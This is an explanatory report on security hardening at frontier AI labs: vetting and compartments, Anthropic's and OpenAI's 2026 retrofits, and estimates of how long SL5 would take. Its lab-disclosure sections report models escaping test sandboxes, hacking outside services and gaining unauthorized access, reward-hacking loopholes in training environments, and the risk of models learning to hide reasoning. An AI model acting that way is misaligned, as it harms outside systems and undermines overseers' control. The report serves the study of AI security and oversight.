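| ISL2 | Teams informally share sensitive research only with people who need it | Security training and exit procedures |
| ISL3 | Named compartments with access lists and separate confidentiality agreements | Screening of new hires, spot checks, software that looks for unusual behavior |
| ISL4 | Encryption between compartments and few shared systems | Limits on travel, reporting of relationships, compulsory vacations |
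| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments | Clearance or an equivalent check, no remote work on insights, housing on site |

At ISL3, a lab can screen new hires and mostly watch the behavior of everyone else, much as the nuclear regulator did in 1991. At ISL5, everyone working on the most sensitive insights needs a clearance or an equivalent check, so the lab must also vet people it already employs. The equivalent check would matter most to non-citizens. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that some measures at this level may need the government's help.

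Compartments restrict honest researchers as well as spies. Among 60 researchers, 1,770 pairs could share ideas. If the lab splits them into six sealed groups of ten, only 270 of those pairs can still talk. A spy in one group sees roughly a sixth of the work, but the lab has also blocked 85 percent of the possible conversations. Most of the blocked pairs would never have talked anyway. The loss comes from separating the few whose ideas would have fitted together, and nobody can identify them beforehand.

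The wartime laboratory at Los Alamos faced the same choice. The Army wanted strict compartments, but the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, held a regular colloquium where scientists from different groups could discuss the whole project. Meanwhile, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist whom British officials had cleared, was passing the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. The openness probably helped the laboratory finish sooner, but it made Fuchs a much better source.

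Strict security can slow safety research as well as work on making models more capable. Much safety research consists of experiments on the newest model, such as training it to misbehave or looking for ways it could get past a monitor. These researchers need broad access to the model's weights, the lab's most valuable file, and waiting for each approval lengthens the experiment. If a lab admits its training team to the compartment months before its safety team, the safety work will fall further behind the models it is meant to examine.

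This is a good reason to give safety researchers early access to the compartment, but it is not a good reason to leave the model exposed. Someone who steals the weights can remove any safeguards the researchers built. Researchers could also run many safety tests through a narrow interface, without access to the weights. Nobody has measured how much a strict regime would slow either kind of work at a frontier lab. The experts in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study largely agreed that the costs would be high but disagreed about whether the protection was worth them.

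### Limiting what one insider can do

A lab can avoid some of this trouble by relying less on judgments about loyalty. It can require two people to approve copying a checkpoint, and it can make vacations compulsory so that a replacement might notice something odd. It can also use a "canary trap", which gives each reader a slightly different version of a document so that a leaked copy identifies its source. Just Security recommends recording what staff ask unreleased models and what the models answer. These rules can apply to everyone regardless of nationality, so they raise fewer problems under discrimination law, though constant monitoring may still offend people.

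Narrower access also makes vetting more practical. Just Security proposes matching the depth of the check to the harm a person could do. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. People who use unreleased models would answer questions about foreign contacts, and the few who can move raw weights or switch off safeguards would face something close to a clearance investigation. RAND's rough target for SL3 allows 20 people to make copies of the weights. A screen that wrongly failed 16 percent of loyal staff would produce about 320 false alarms in a lab of 2,000, but only about three among those 20. A lab can investigate three people carefully while they do other work.

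None of this stops a researcher from explaining a new training method over dinner. The recorder at OpenAI was in a conference room, where it could have recorded such ideas without anyone opening a file.

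## What AI labs have disclosed about their own hardening

Anthropic and OpenAI both spent part of 2026 adding protection to systems they were already using to train and test their newest models. Their published accounts are the most direct evidence of what a retrofit involves at a frontier lab. But both companies want customers, investors and governments to think they are secure, and both have good reason to hide details that would help an attacker. Their admissions about what the work displaced, missed or postponed are therefore more informative than their lists of achievements.

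### Anthropic's spring hardening

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began directing a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on August 31, says the company's exposure was growing faster than its defenses. Its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, staff were running more AI agents than older access controls and monitoring could handle, and engineers kept adding infrastructure.

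Anthropic listed six results:

- Fewer people and programs have standing access to systems holding model weights or customer data.
- Computing clusters use default-deny egress.
- Internal services check each other's identity before they exchange data.
- Engineers have retired old infrastructure configurations and some shared internal services.
- Jobs run in more tightly isolated environments.
- Security staff can see more of what happens on each machine, as it happens.

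The first result moves Anthropic toward RAND's SL3, which allows no standing access to the weights. None of the six is the kind of hardware measure that distinguishes SL4, though Anthropic may not have disclosed all its measures.

The list has no figures, so a lab that cut its standing accounts from 400 to 300 could describe the result in the same words as one that cut them to 10. A cluster that blocks outgoing traffic by default may have five exceptions or five thousand. The NSA's auditors had the same difficulty with a reduction that had no starting number, even though they, unlike outside readers of the list, could visit the sites.

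Anthropic said it redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and that some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features. If the 150 engineers stayed for three months and each cost the company $1 million a year, their labor came to about $38 million. Pausing features may have cost more, but Anthropic gave no estimate.

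Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had by early summer. The process resembles the restart reviews at Los Alamos, except that Anthropic's own managers set the criteria and no outside official had to approve the result.

About three months is very fast compared with the years Google took to move its staff off a trusted network. Anthropic's systems are younger, and it assigned many people to the work at once. But a company can truthfully report "reducing" access and "tightening" isolation long before it has finished.

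### A month-long freeze on training environments

Anthropic also had to clean up the code it uses for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives a score. Each task comes in a small simulated setting called an environment. By the spring, staff were producing environments faster than they could vet them. Some had loopholes that let a model score well without doing the task, which can teach it to cheat.

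Anthropic had also accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in some training runs. It avoids this because it may teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Engineers traced the accident to several misconfigurations and found other problems that came from "messy code accumulating over time."

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. One group rebuilt the underlying software while the environments' owners tested and fixed their own work. Reviewers flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for loopholes, broken tasks or misconfigurations, and let each one back only after its owner fixed it.

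Labs rarely publish the share of their working code that fails a review. The true share of flawed environments at Anthropic may have been higher than the company found, since it says its detection tools missed some and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic didn't say how many environments it had, so the amount of repair work is unknown.

The freeze mainly concerned the quality of training, but flawed training can also create a security problem. In an experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which models could cheat. In simulated tests, that model tended to break out of its sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs) and attack other systems, including ones outside the company. Anthropic's ordinary models did not behave as badly in the same tests. The experiment used a much higher concentration of bad environments than a normal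 training run would, but it suggests that flaws in training code can make a model more likely to break into other systems.

### The route through somebody else's machines

On July 30, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. The company had turned off the models' cyber safeguards for testing, and an outside evaluator's test environment had internet access by mistake. Days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

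Anthropic wrote that its internal security had not contributed to the July 30 incidents. But it conceded that the spring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties, and that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation predicts this kind of failure, because one unchecked route is enough to cause it. Here, the unchecked route ran through a partner's computers, which a review of Anthropic's own systems could easily overlook.

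Anthropic then paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own evaluations. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Its staff built a classifier (an automatic detector) that blocks escape attempts as they happen, and moved the most dangerous tests to stronger isolation. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, though some environments were still awaiting human review.

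### The roadmap's moving dates

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates, and records each change to it. Anthropic's *Previous goals* contains the old versions, so outsiders can follow one security project through most of a year. The project was meant to test, in a very small mock research environment, how the company's main work would run under extreme isolation and how much productivity it would lose.

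| Date in 2026 | Change to the isolation project |
|---|---|
| February 19 | One of several candidates, with up to three to start by April 1 |
| April 2 | Under way, with a list of needed components and rough costs due May 15 |
| May 5 | Deadline moved to September 30 to free staff for basic hardening |
| October 19 | Prototype and list of controls reported, with the first controls going into production |

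The postponement in May was probably sensible, because an air gap around a few machines would have done little good while too many accounts could read the weights elsewhere. But a project to prepare for the most capable attackers lost its staff to more basic security work within about a month of starting. Labs that are short of security engineers will often have to choose between the two.

In the May update, Anthropic also wrote that, after early discussions, it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. It gave no reasons in public. By October it was more positive and planned to put some inference systems, which run finished models, into isolated environments "in the near future."

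Those statements are compatible, because model serving is easier to isolate than model research. Anthropic's plan therefore doesn't show whether its researchers could work behind an air gap.

The prototype also left out much of what isolation would require. Anthropic said it had focused on running real workloads to measure the loss of productivity, not on matching physical security. The October update doesn't report the measured loss, which would be very useful to other labs. Anthropic's other candidates in February included confidential computing throughout a model's development, access to models only through narrow interfaces, and continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles. It chose none of these in April, though it may have pursued them outside the roadmap.

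Anthropic's main security goal is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements across the company by July 1, 2027. It added data center physical security and platform security to this goal in October, as it began building more of its own data centers. Anthropic redacted parts of the public roadmap, which it says was partly to avoid informing attackers. A "strong majority" is an awkward measure because, as Anthropic writes in describing the same goal, the strength of security depends on the weakest link. If the list had 40 items, the company might finish 30 and reasonably call the goal met, even if the other ten were the hardest.

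Anthropic's roadmap doesn't commit the company to its dates. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company calls the roadmap's items public goals, not commitments. In the policy, Anthropic separates what it expects to do regardless of its competitors from stronger measures that it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to take alone. A public record of missed and moved dates still puts some pressure on managers, and most companies offer less.

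### A six-week delay in training

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended, and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in full.

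Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in previous months. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the new group includes several senior leaders from the teams that build its models. The company hasn't said how many will work on security. In the spring, engineers went back to their usual work once they had met the exit criteria, but the dozens who moved more recently will stay indefinitely. Anthropic seems to have concluded that a few months of intensive work was not enough.

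*Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that part of Anthropic's new work is to replace outside software with its own code. This moves Anthropic closer to RAND's rule for software at SL5. But new code tends to have more flaws than old code, and fewer outsiders will look for flaws in code that Anthropic keeps private.

Some critics doubted that the delay would slow Anthropic much. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though they thought their model slightly underestimated the effect. Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods through smaller-scale research while the large run waits. Amodei acknowledged in a footnote that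 this would make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

Lifland's estimate concerns when dangerous models will arrive, but the security benefit of the delay depends on what engineers finish before there are new weights to steal. Six weeks is a short time for that work. Unless Anthropic extends the delay, which Amodei says it may, pretraining will start about six months before the July 2027 target for broad hardening. Anthropic could use some of those months too, since an early checkpoint is worth less to a thief than a finished model, but it would be adding protection around a training run in progress.

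A commenter on StanislavKrym's post questioned whether the delay was real, suggesting that Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a pretense. Outsiders can't see how a lab schedules its chips, so they have little evidence beyond the company's word and the risk that a false claim would leak. Anthropic also became a listed company in November, so shareholders could sue if it had materially misled them.

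Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even the standard that Anthropic hopes others will copy "woefully inadequate", and thinks the company's lead encourages rivals to race. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that a leading company speeds up the field, but argues that it can also get its competitors to adopt better practices.

The delay offers a little evidence on whether spending time on security hurts a lab competitively. Amodei called six weeks very substantial when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan. Rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in breaking encryption were circulating at the same time, so one morning's trading is only weak evidence that investors didn't treat the delay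 as a disaster.

### OpenAI's two rounds of changes

OpenAI tightened its security in 2025, mainly against espionage. In July, the Financial Times reported that the company had sped up this work after DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released a rival model in January. OpenAI vetted staff more strictly, limited who could discuss a project, kept some of its technology on offline systems and required fingerprint scans for some rooms. It also blocked outbound network connections unless they were explicitly approved (default-deny egress), strengthened data center security and hired more security staff. The newspaper didn't report how much of the company each change covered.

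A year later, OpenAI had to strengthen its defenses against its own models. In July 2026, models under test escaped a controlled environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic's August post adds that the models used a previously unknown vulnerability to get out of a sealed sandbox. Either the 2025 policy of default-deny egress did not cover that sandbox, or the models got around it.

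Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided in early August to slow development of its next model, Astra, until suitable safeguards were ready. Later that month, the company disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI said in its announcement, quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, that it had used the time to harden and attack its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

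OpenAI also paused research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use the internet. According to TechSpot, many jobs involving Astra stayed suspended until they met new requirements for sandboxing, network isolation, reduced privileges, security logging and simulated attacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that others had to wait while engineers moved them to upgraded environments, and that OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work in the move.

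OpenAI said the changes took substantial engineering work and that it had "incurred great cost", but gave no amount. A lab may not know the amount, as Los Alamos didn't after its stand-down. Pausing a training run also delays progress, a loss that never appears on a bill.

About a month after announcing the August upgrades, OpenAI paused training again because its agents had escaped another sandbox (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). OpenAI's next account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes how the company moved training and evaluation into offline environments, attacked them with its strongest models and resumed frontier training. OpenAI therefore needed a little over two months from the August announcement, and a second failure, to reach a design it trusted enough to continue.

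EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI now also monitors all internal use of models that have tools. In October 2026 METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported gaps in how OpenAI had been monitoring its internal agents. According to Deutscher, by November 30 OpenAI had taken a step similar to Anthropic's training delay with its next flagship model.

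Much of this work would also help against spies. Blocking a network connection stops a terabyte of weights from leaving through it, whether a person or a model is sending them. But a sandbox mainly protects everything outside it from the program inside, and a foreign agent may start outside, with an employee's password or a job in the data center. Even if OpenAI built a sandbox that no model could escape, someone who administers the storage could still steal the weights.

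### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The best-known safety frameworks from three other labs describe standards and plans, so they contain little about how retrofits turn out. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework matched dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels. It recommended SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research, and noted that one lab's precautions do much less good if other labs don't take them.

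In its February 2025 Frontier AI Framework, Meta promised to restrict a high-risk model to a core research team and protect it against theft. For the most dangerous models, it limited that protection to what was technically feasible and commercially practicable. In its August 2025 risk management framework, xAI described its security as sufficient to keep a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical model information, a claim that does not cover state attackers.

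*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that models from Google and Meta were among those that escaped internal test environments in the summer of 2026.

### Fast controls and slow proof

The disclosures suggest that a frontier lab can make useful changes within weeks or months when its leaders are willing to stop other work. Anthropic rebuilt its training environments in about a month, and most of the teams it redirected finished within about three. Broad coverage takes longer, since even if Anthropic meets its July 2027 target, about 15 months will have passed since the spring effort began, and some items on its list may still be unfinished. Anthropic hasn't said that completing the list would achieve SL5, so the 15 months shouldn't be read as an estimate for reaching that level.

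Both companies kept serving customers and paused only new features, certain training runs or the riskiest tests. This limited the damage to their businesses, but it also means nobody has observed a frontier lab under the restrictions that RAND's experts thought most disruptive. Engineers returned to product work after the spring effort, whereas the loss of convenience under SL5 would be permanent.

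A lab that had kept state attackers out and a lab that had been robbed without noticing could honestly publish the same list of controls and report no known theft. If Ladish is right that victims miss most state attacks, such a report is weak reassurance. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem in its roadmap, where it describes its models as "highly protected" against most attackers but adds that it can't assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

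Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that in September Anthropic began giving independent evaluators permanent access. Johnson names METR, SecureBio and Accenture among them. These evaluators could check whether a control exists and how many exceptions it has, which would fill some of the gaps in the spring list, but they would have a harder time judging whether the control would stop a foreign intelligence service.

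Amodei proposes that auditors also carry out simulated attacks on the protection around model weights, according to Deutscher. An audit team might spend a few million dollars over several months. The kind of state operation that SL5 is meant to stop can spend hundreds of times as much, and can bribe an employee or tamper with equipment before it reaches the lab. AI models now let a small team try far more technical attacks than it once could, but auditors still can't legally blackmail an engineer. A successful simulated attack would show that the defenses can be breached, but a failed one would show only that they held against that team, with that budget, using legal methods.

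## Expert estimates of how long a lab would need

Published estimates of the time a frontier lab would need to reach SL5 range from about two to five years. The experts know the field well, but they had no finished example to learn from, and they weren't all estimating the same thing.

### What RAND's figures rest on

RAND (2024) lists eight urgent measures, such as gathering all copies of the weights into a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access, and considers most of them feasible "within about a year given prioritization". It says defenses against the most capable states may take "significant time (e.g., five years)" to develop and install. SL4 falls somewhere in between.

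Of the 32 experts RAND interviewed, 14 held senior posts at frontier AI companies and six were government specialists in information security. RAND asked them to score how feasible each type of attack was, showed them the draft scores, and held workshops where they could debate the results. RAND describes no such process for the time estimates. Its published interview questions cover threats, countermeasures and costs, but not how long anything would take. The interviewers varied their questions, so some experts may have discussed timing. Still, "e.g., five years" looks more like an informed illustration than an average of 32 forecasts.

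Some of the five years would go to research. RAND wanted a sealed module to hold the weights, but nobody had settled how many of these modules could stay synchronized during training, or how to stop a user from reconstructing the weights from their answers. SL4 also requires auditing the source code in every piece of hardware, and RAND calls network cards and GPUs a particularly large gap.

The experts' disagreement about the higher levels matters more to the schedule than any single figure. Some thought SL3 measures could stop every attacker, in which case a lab might need only a year or two of work on permissions and interfaces. Others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top state operation, in which case no amount of time would be enough. The five years is an estimate of how long the listed measures would take, and the experts did not agree that completing them would make the weights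 safe.

### The SL5 Task Force's target

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, works to prepare labs for that level. Its technical group has about 100 members, including security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data center companies. In the first draft of its standard, dated March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues aim to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. They also want a lab to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

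The draft contains 43 controls, written as additions to the catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use. Fourteen concern acquisition and supply chains, and another 11 concern networks, encryption and the separation of systems. The draft includes only the controls that a lab must plan years ahead, and later versions are meant to cover the many others a lab would need.

Thiergart and colleagues start with facilities, hardware and workforce because a lab can't add these on short notice. The rooms that hold the weights need walls, floors and ceilings that form an unbroken enclosure, and their design should include as much shielding against stray radio signals as possible. Chip designers have to include security features before they send a design to the factory. The lab also has to build a five-level vetting program, and only people at the highest level may enter the most sensitive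 rooms without an escort.

The draft does not say how long any control would take to implement, so 2028 or 2029 is a goal rather than a date calculated from the work required. The date may partly reflect when labs will need the protection. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a lab close to fully automating its own AI research, and they note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028.

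Three of the SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* could each delay that goal. One is whether a private company can vet staff well enough without the government. Another is whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned training data, which may require a research breakthrough. The last is whether encrypted connections between distant sites can withstand a state attacker. A lab can't schedule a breakthrough or a new law the way it schedules construction.

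### A national sprint

Nevo proposes a national effort lasting two to three years, coordinated by the White House and involving the Defense, Commerce and Energy Departments, the intelligence agencies and others. This is shorter than the five years in the RAND report that Nevo led, but the effort aims to have the tools for SL5 ready, not to have every lab using them.

For new security hardware, Nevo's minimum goal is level 5 on the government's nine-level scale of technology readiness. At that level, engineers have tested a component in realistic conditions but are still well short of a finished product. The government would first do a feasibility study, then build the pilot facilities, and then build the full-scale data centers. Two to three years could plausibly be enough for the study, the pilots and many of the tools, but it seems too short to build the full-scale data centers as well.

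Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise labs that may need the top security levels to plan buildings, personnel programs and supply chain checks now, since full implementation could be years away. They do not estimate how many years it would take to protect research ideas.

### A critical path for an invented lab

None of these sources includes a schedule showing which jobs have to wait for others. The example below illustrates how one would work for a hypothetical lab that wants to move its most sensitive training and research into an isolated facility. The durations, in months, are assumptions.

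| Work | Can start | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access clean-up | Immediately | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Network separation | After access clean-up | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Code hardening | After access clean-up | 9 | 18 | 30 |
| Vetting | After access clean-up | 8 | 12 | 18 |
| Chip replacement | Immediately | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| Facilities | Immediately | 18 | 30 | 42 |
| Moving in and testing | After everything else | 4 | 6 | 12 |

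Some of the figures are based on real cases. Most of the teams in Anthropic's spring effort finished in about three months, and top secret clearances recently took about eight months. The slow figure for chips assumes that no suitable chip is on sale and the lab must wait for a new design. The figures for facilities are the least certain, because nobody has built a data center of this kind.

The lab has to clean up access before it can decide whom to vet, separate the network or choose which code to harden, because those jobs depend on knowing who needs the weights and which programs use them. Construction and chip orders can start immediately, though the lab will have to guess how much space and computing power it needs. OPM made a similar guess when it built its new environment before it had a full list of what had to move there.

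In the middle case, network separation and vetting finish in month 18, code hardening and chip replacement in month 24, and the facility in month 30. Moving in takes another six months, for a total of 36 months. Doing the same jobs one after another would take nine years. The fast case takes 22 months and the slow case takes 60. If the lab started in January 2027, it would finish around the end of October 2028 in the fast case, the end of 2029 in the middle case, or the end of 2031 in the slow case.

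The critical path, the longest chain of jobs that must follow one another, determines the total time. It includes the building in the fast and middle cases and the chips in the slow case.

Now suppose the lab doubles its engineering staff. New engineers need time to learn the systems, so assume the clean-up, network, code and moving jobs take a third less time, rather than half. The building, chips and vetting take as long as before.

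| Change to the middle case | Total in months |
|---|---|
| None | 36 |
| Twice as many engineers | 34 |
| An existing building, ready in 12 months | 30 |
| An existing building, and suitable chips in 12 months | 30 |
| Both of these, and twice as many engineers | 20 |

Doubling the staff saves ten months if a building and chips are available within a year, but only two months if the lab still has to wait for a building. Hiring before the building is settled could still be worthwhile, because the clean-up and hardening improve the lab's protection as soon as they are done, but it would hardly change when the lab reaches SL5.

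The middle case is also more optimistic than it looks. The lab can't move in until five jobs are complete. If each had an 80 percent chance of being ready by month 30, and the delays were unrelated, the chance that all five would be ready would be only about 33 percent. Delays often share a cause, such as a budget cut, and this overlap would raise the chance somewhat. Even so, a manager who adds up reasonable estimates for each job will probably promise a date that is too early.

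The Task Force's six-month switch corresponds to the last row of the schedule. It is plausible only if the lab already has the building, the chips, the vetted staff and the hardened code, which took 30 months in the middle case. An executive who decides to wait for a clear threat because the switch takes six months has overlooked that preparation time.

### How much AI labor would help

AI could greatly shorten some of these jobs. A lab could have thousands of AI agents rewrite its tools, much as Anthropic used Claude to write proofs for open-source libraries. But even if the agents cut code hardening from 18 months to nothing, the total in the middle case would still be 36 months, because the building takes 30. If the building and chips were ready within a year, the same speed-up would cut the total from 30 months to 24, and network separation and vetting would then delay the move.

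Separating networks involves software work, such as finding every program that makes an outside connection, and physical work on cables, network equipment and shielded rooms. AI can trace permissions when a lab cleans up access, but a manager may still have to decide whether a researcher needs the raw weights, and the researcher may object.

Contractors have to order, install and test the building's concrete, steel and electrical equipment. AI can help with drawings and permit applications, but it can't shorten the wait for an inspector. It can also speed up chip design and checking, but a factory still has to make the chips, and the lab has to persuade a chip company to include features that most customers don't want. Vetting depends on interviews, records held by other organizations and, for some staff, a government that sponsors clearances.

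The strongest argument for a larger effect is that AI might reduce how much the lab has to build and how many people it has to vet. If agents did most of the research inside the enclave, the lab might need to vet 30 people instead of 300, and fewer researchers would complain about the isolation. However, Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised model as a kind of insider threat. They also warn that attackers could plant text to fool AI systems that review or harden code. The lab would therefore have to protect and check its AI systems before relying on their work.

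AI labor will probably shorten the early stages by months, which matters because the weights are exposed in the meantime. There is little reason to think it could cut the whole process from years to months unless somebody has already built the facility.

### Retrofit the existing systems

A stepwise retrofit protects the lab soonest. In the invented schedule, access clean-up makes theft harder within six months, while the new building gives no protection until month 36 and might never be finished. RAND generally recommends that labs implement one security level properly before they spend heavily on the next. The security team also learns from each step about the systems it will later have to move. Anthropic chose this approach in May 2026, when it moved staff from its isolation prototype to basic hardening.

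The main objection is that a lab can't reach SL5 through small steps alone. A lab can remove permissions one at a time, but it can't gradually turn a rented hall in a shared data center into a shielded enclosure. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet even SL4's requirements for isolating the weights. A lab that completed each level before starting the next would also leave the building, which takes longest, until last. RAND therefore makes an exception for organizations that have to climb several levels within a few years, and says they should start the slow measures for the higher levels in parallel.

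### Build a separate enclave

A lab that builds an enclave can leave behind years of accumulated code and permissions and design the new environment around a small trusted computing base. In the Task Force's draft, the enclaves that hold weights sit inside a larger isolated network. Many researchers could work on that network without direct access to the weights, so the strictest rules would fall mainly on the systems that most need them.

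Some practitioners object that labs will never accept the isolation required. One with long experience of high-assurance work describes a familiar pattern in which the security specialist explains the only way to get the protection the customer wants, but the customer refuses, installs something much weaker and calls it equivalent. On this view, an estimate of three or five years is irrelevant because the lab will abandon the work before finishing it.

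A lab could refuse many of the draft's requirements. The draft bans interactive coding inside the enclaves, so a researcher could no longer open a notebook and try an idea on the weights. Engineers would have to test and sign all code before it ran there. Each enclave must fit in a single facility, and no network may link one enclave directly to another. A lab that trains one model across several data centers would have to carry large transfers between them on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may rule out such training, and they offer daily deliveries of training updates as a speculative alternative.

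The objection is strong, but recent events weaken it a little. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI moved its frontier training and evaluation into offline environments after its models escaped from earlier environments. Executives will evidently accept some isolation when the danger is obvious and training can't otherwise resume. They have not yet accepted the rest of SL5, including the two-person rule, shielded rooms and the end of remote work on the weights.

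Certification could also be weaker than it appears, because under the draft a company's own security chief or site manager certifies its facilities. The Task Force lists as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. An outside inspector with the power to refuse certification would be the best safeguard against the pattern the practitioner describes.

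### Sprint with government help

The government can supply things that a lab can't buy, including security clearances, warnings from intelligence agencies, and techniques for making hardware resist tampering that it has not yet shared. The NSA certifies stronger network encryption devices than private companies can normally get, and only government contractors can use the government's program for trusted chip factories. A new law could also settle the conflicts between vetting and employment rules. Nevo proposes that the government own the large secure data centers and run them through partnerships like those that operate the national laboratories. This would also address the problem that no single lab wants to pay for protection that mostly benefits others.

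But a sprint is least useful for the jobs on the critical path. The 30-day federal sprint in 2015 could rely on smart cards that agencies had already issued. An emergency order in 2028 could remove people's access overnight, but construction and chip production would take as long as ever. Congress would also have to approve tens of billions of dollars. The lab might lose control over who could work there, including its foreign researchers, and it would depend on agencies that have struggled to secure their own systems.

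The three routes compete for staff and money, but a lab can pursue all three. The invented lab's best plan is to clean up access immediately, order the building and chips at the same time, and ask the government for help with vetting before an emergency. If the lab later decides it doesn't need SL5, it will have wasted part of the construction money. If it delays the order until it is certain, the project will take that much longer.

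### How earlier forecasts have fared

A few dated forecasts are now old enough to compare with events.

| Forecast | Made in | Due by | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND: most urgent measures feasible within about a year, if labs make them a priority | 2024 | Mid-2025 | Some still in progress in 2026 |
| *AI 2027*: a leading lab at SL2, working toward SL3 | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Roughly right, perhaps slightly pessimistic |
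| Task Force: SL5 available as an option within three years | May 2025 | May 2028 | Goal now 2028 or 2029 |
| Nevo: national effort over two to three years | 2025 | 2027 or 2028 | Some government help offered in June 2026 |
| RAND: defenses against top states, "e.g., five years" | 2024 | About 2029 | Too early to judge |

Anthropic was still reducing standing access to its weights in the spring of 2026, nearly two years after RAND called for fewer people to have access, but the work went quickly once the company gave it priority. The delay doesn't prove RAND's one-year figure wrong, because that figure was conditional. At least for basic measures, a lab may take longer to decide on the work than to do it, and an estimate that counts from the decision will leave out most of the delay.

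*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, described a fictional leading lab that in early 2026 could keep out only fairly low-priority attacks and had little prospect of protecting itself against states. This can be compared only loosely with the newsletter's estimate that real labs were at roughly SL3 in 2026, which was one outsider's view. In the scenario, China also steals the leading lab's weights in early 2027, a date still in the future.

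In a May 2025 talk, *Security* (2025), one of the Task Force's leaders described a group of about 40 people that wanted labs to have the option of SL5 within three years, "ideally shorter". Ten months later, the group was much larger and its target was 2028 or 2029. That is a delay of anywhere from nothing to about a year and a half, depending on whether the target means early 2028 or the end of 2029. In the invented lab's middle case, a building ordered in January 2027 would be ready in mid-2029.
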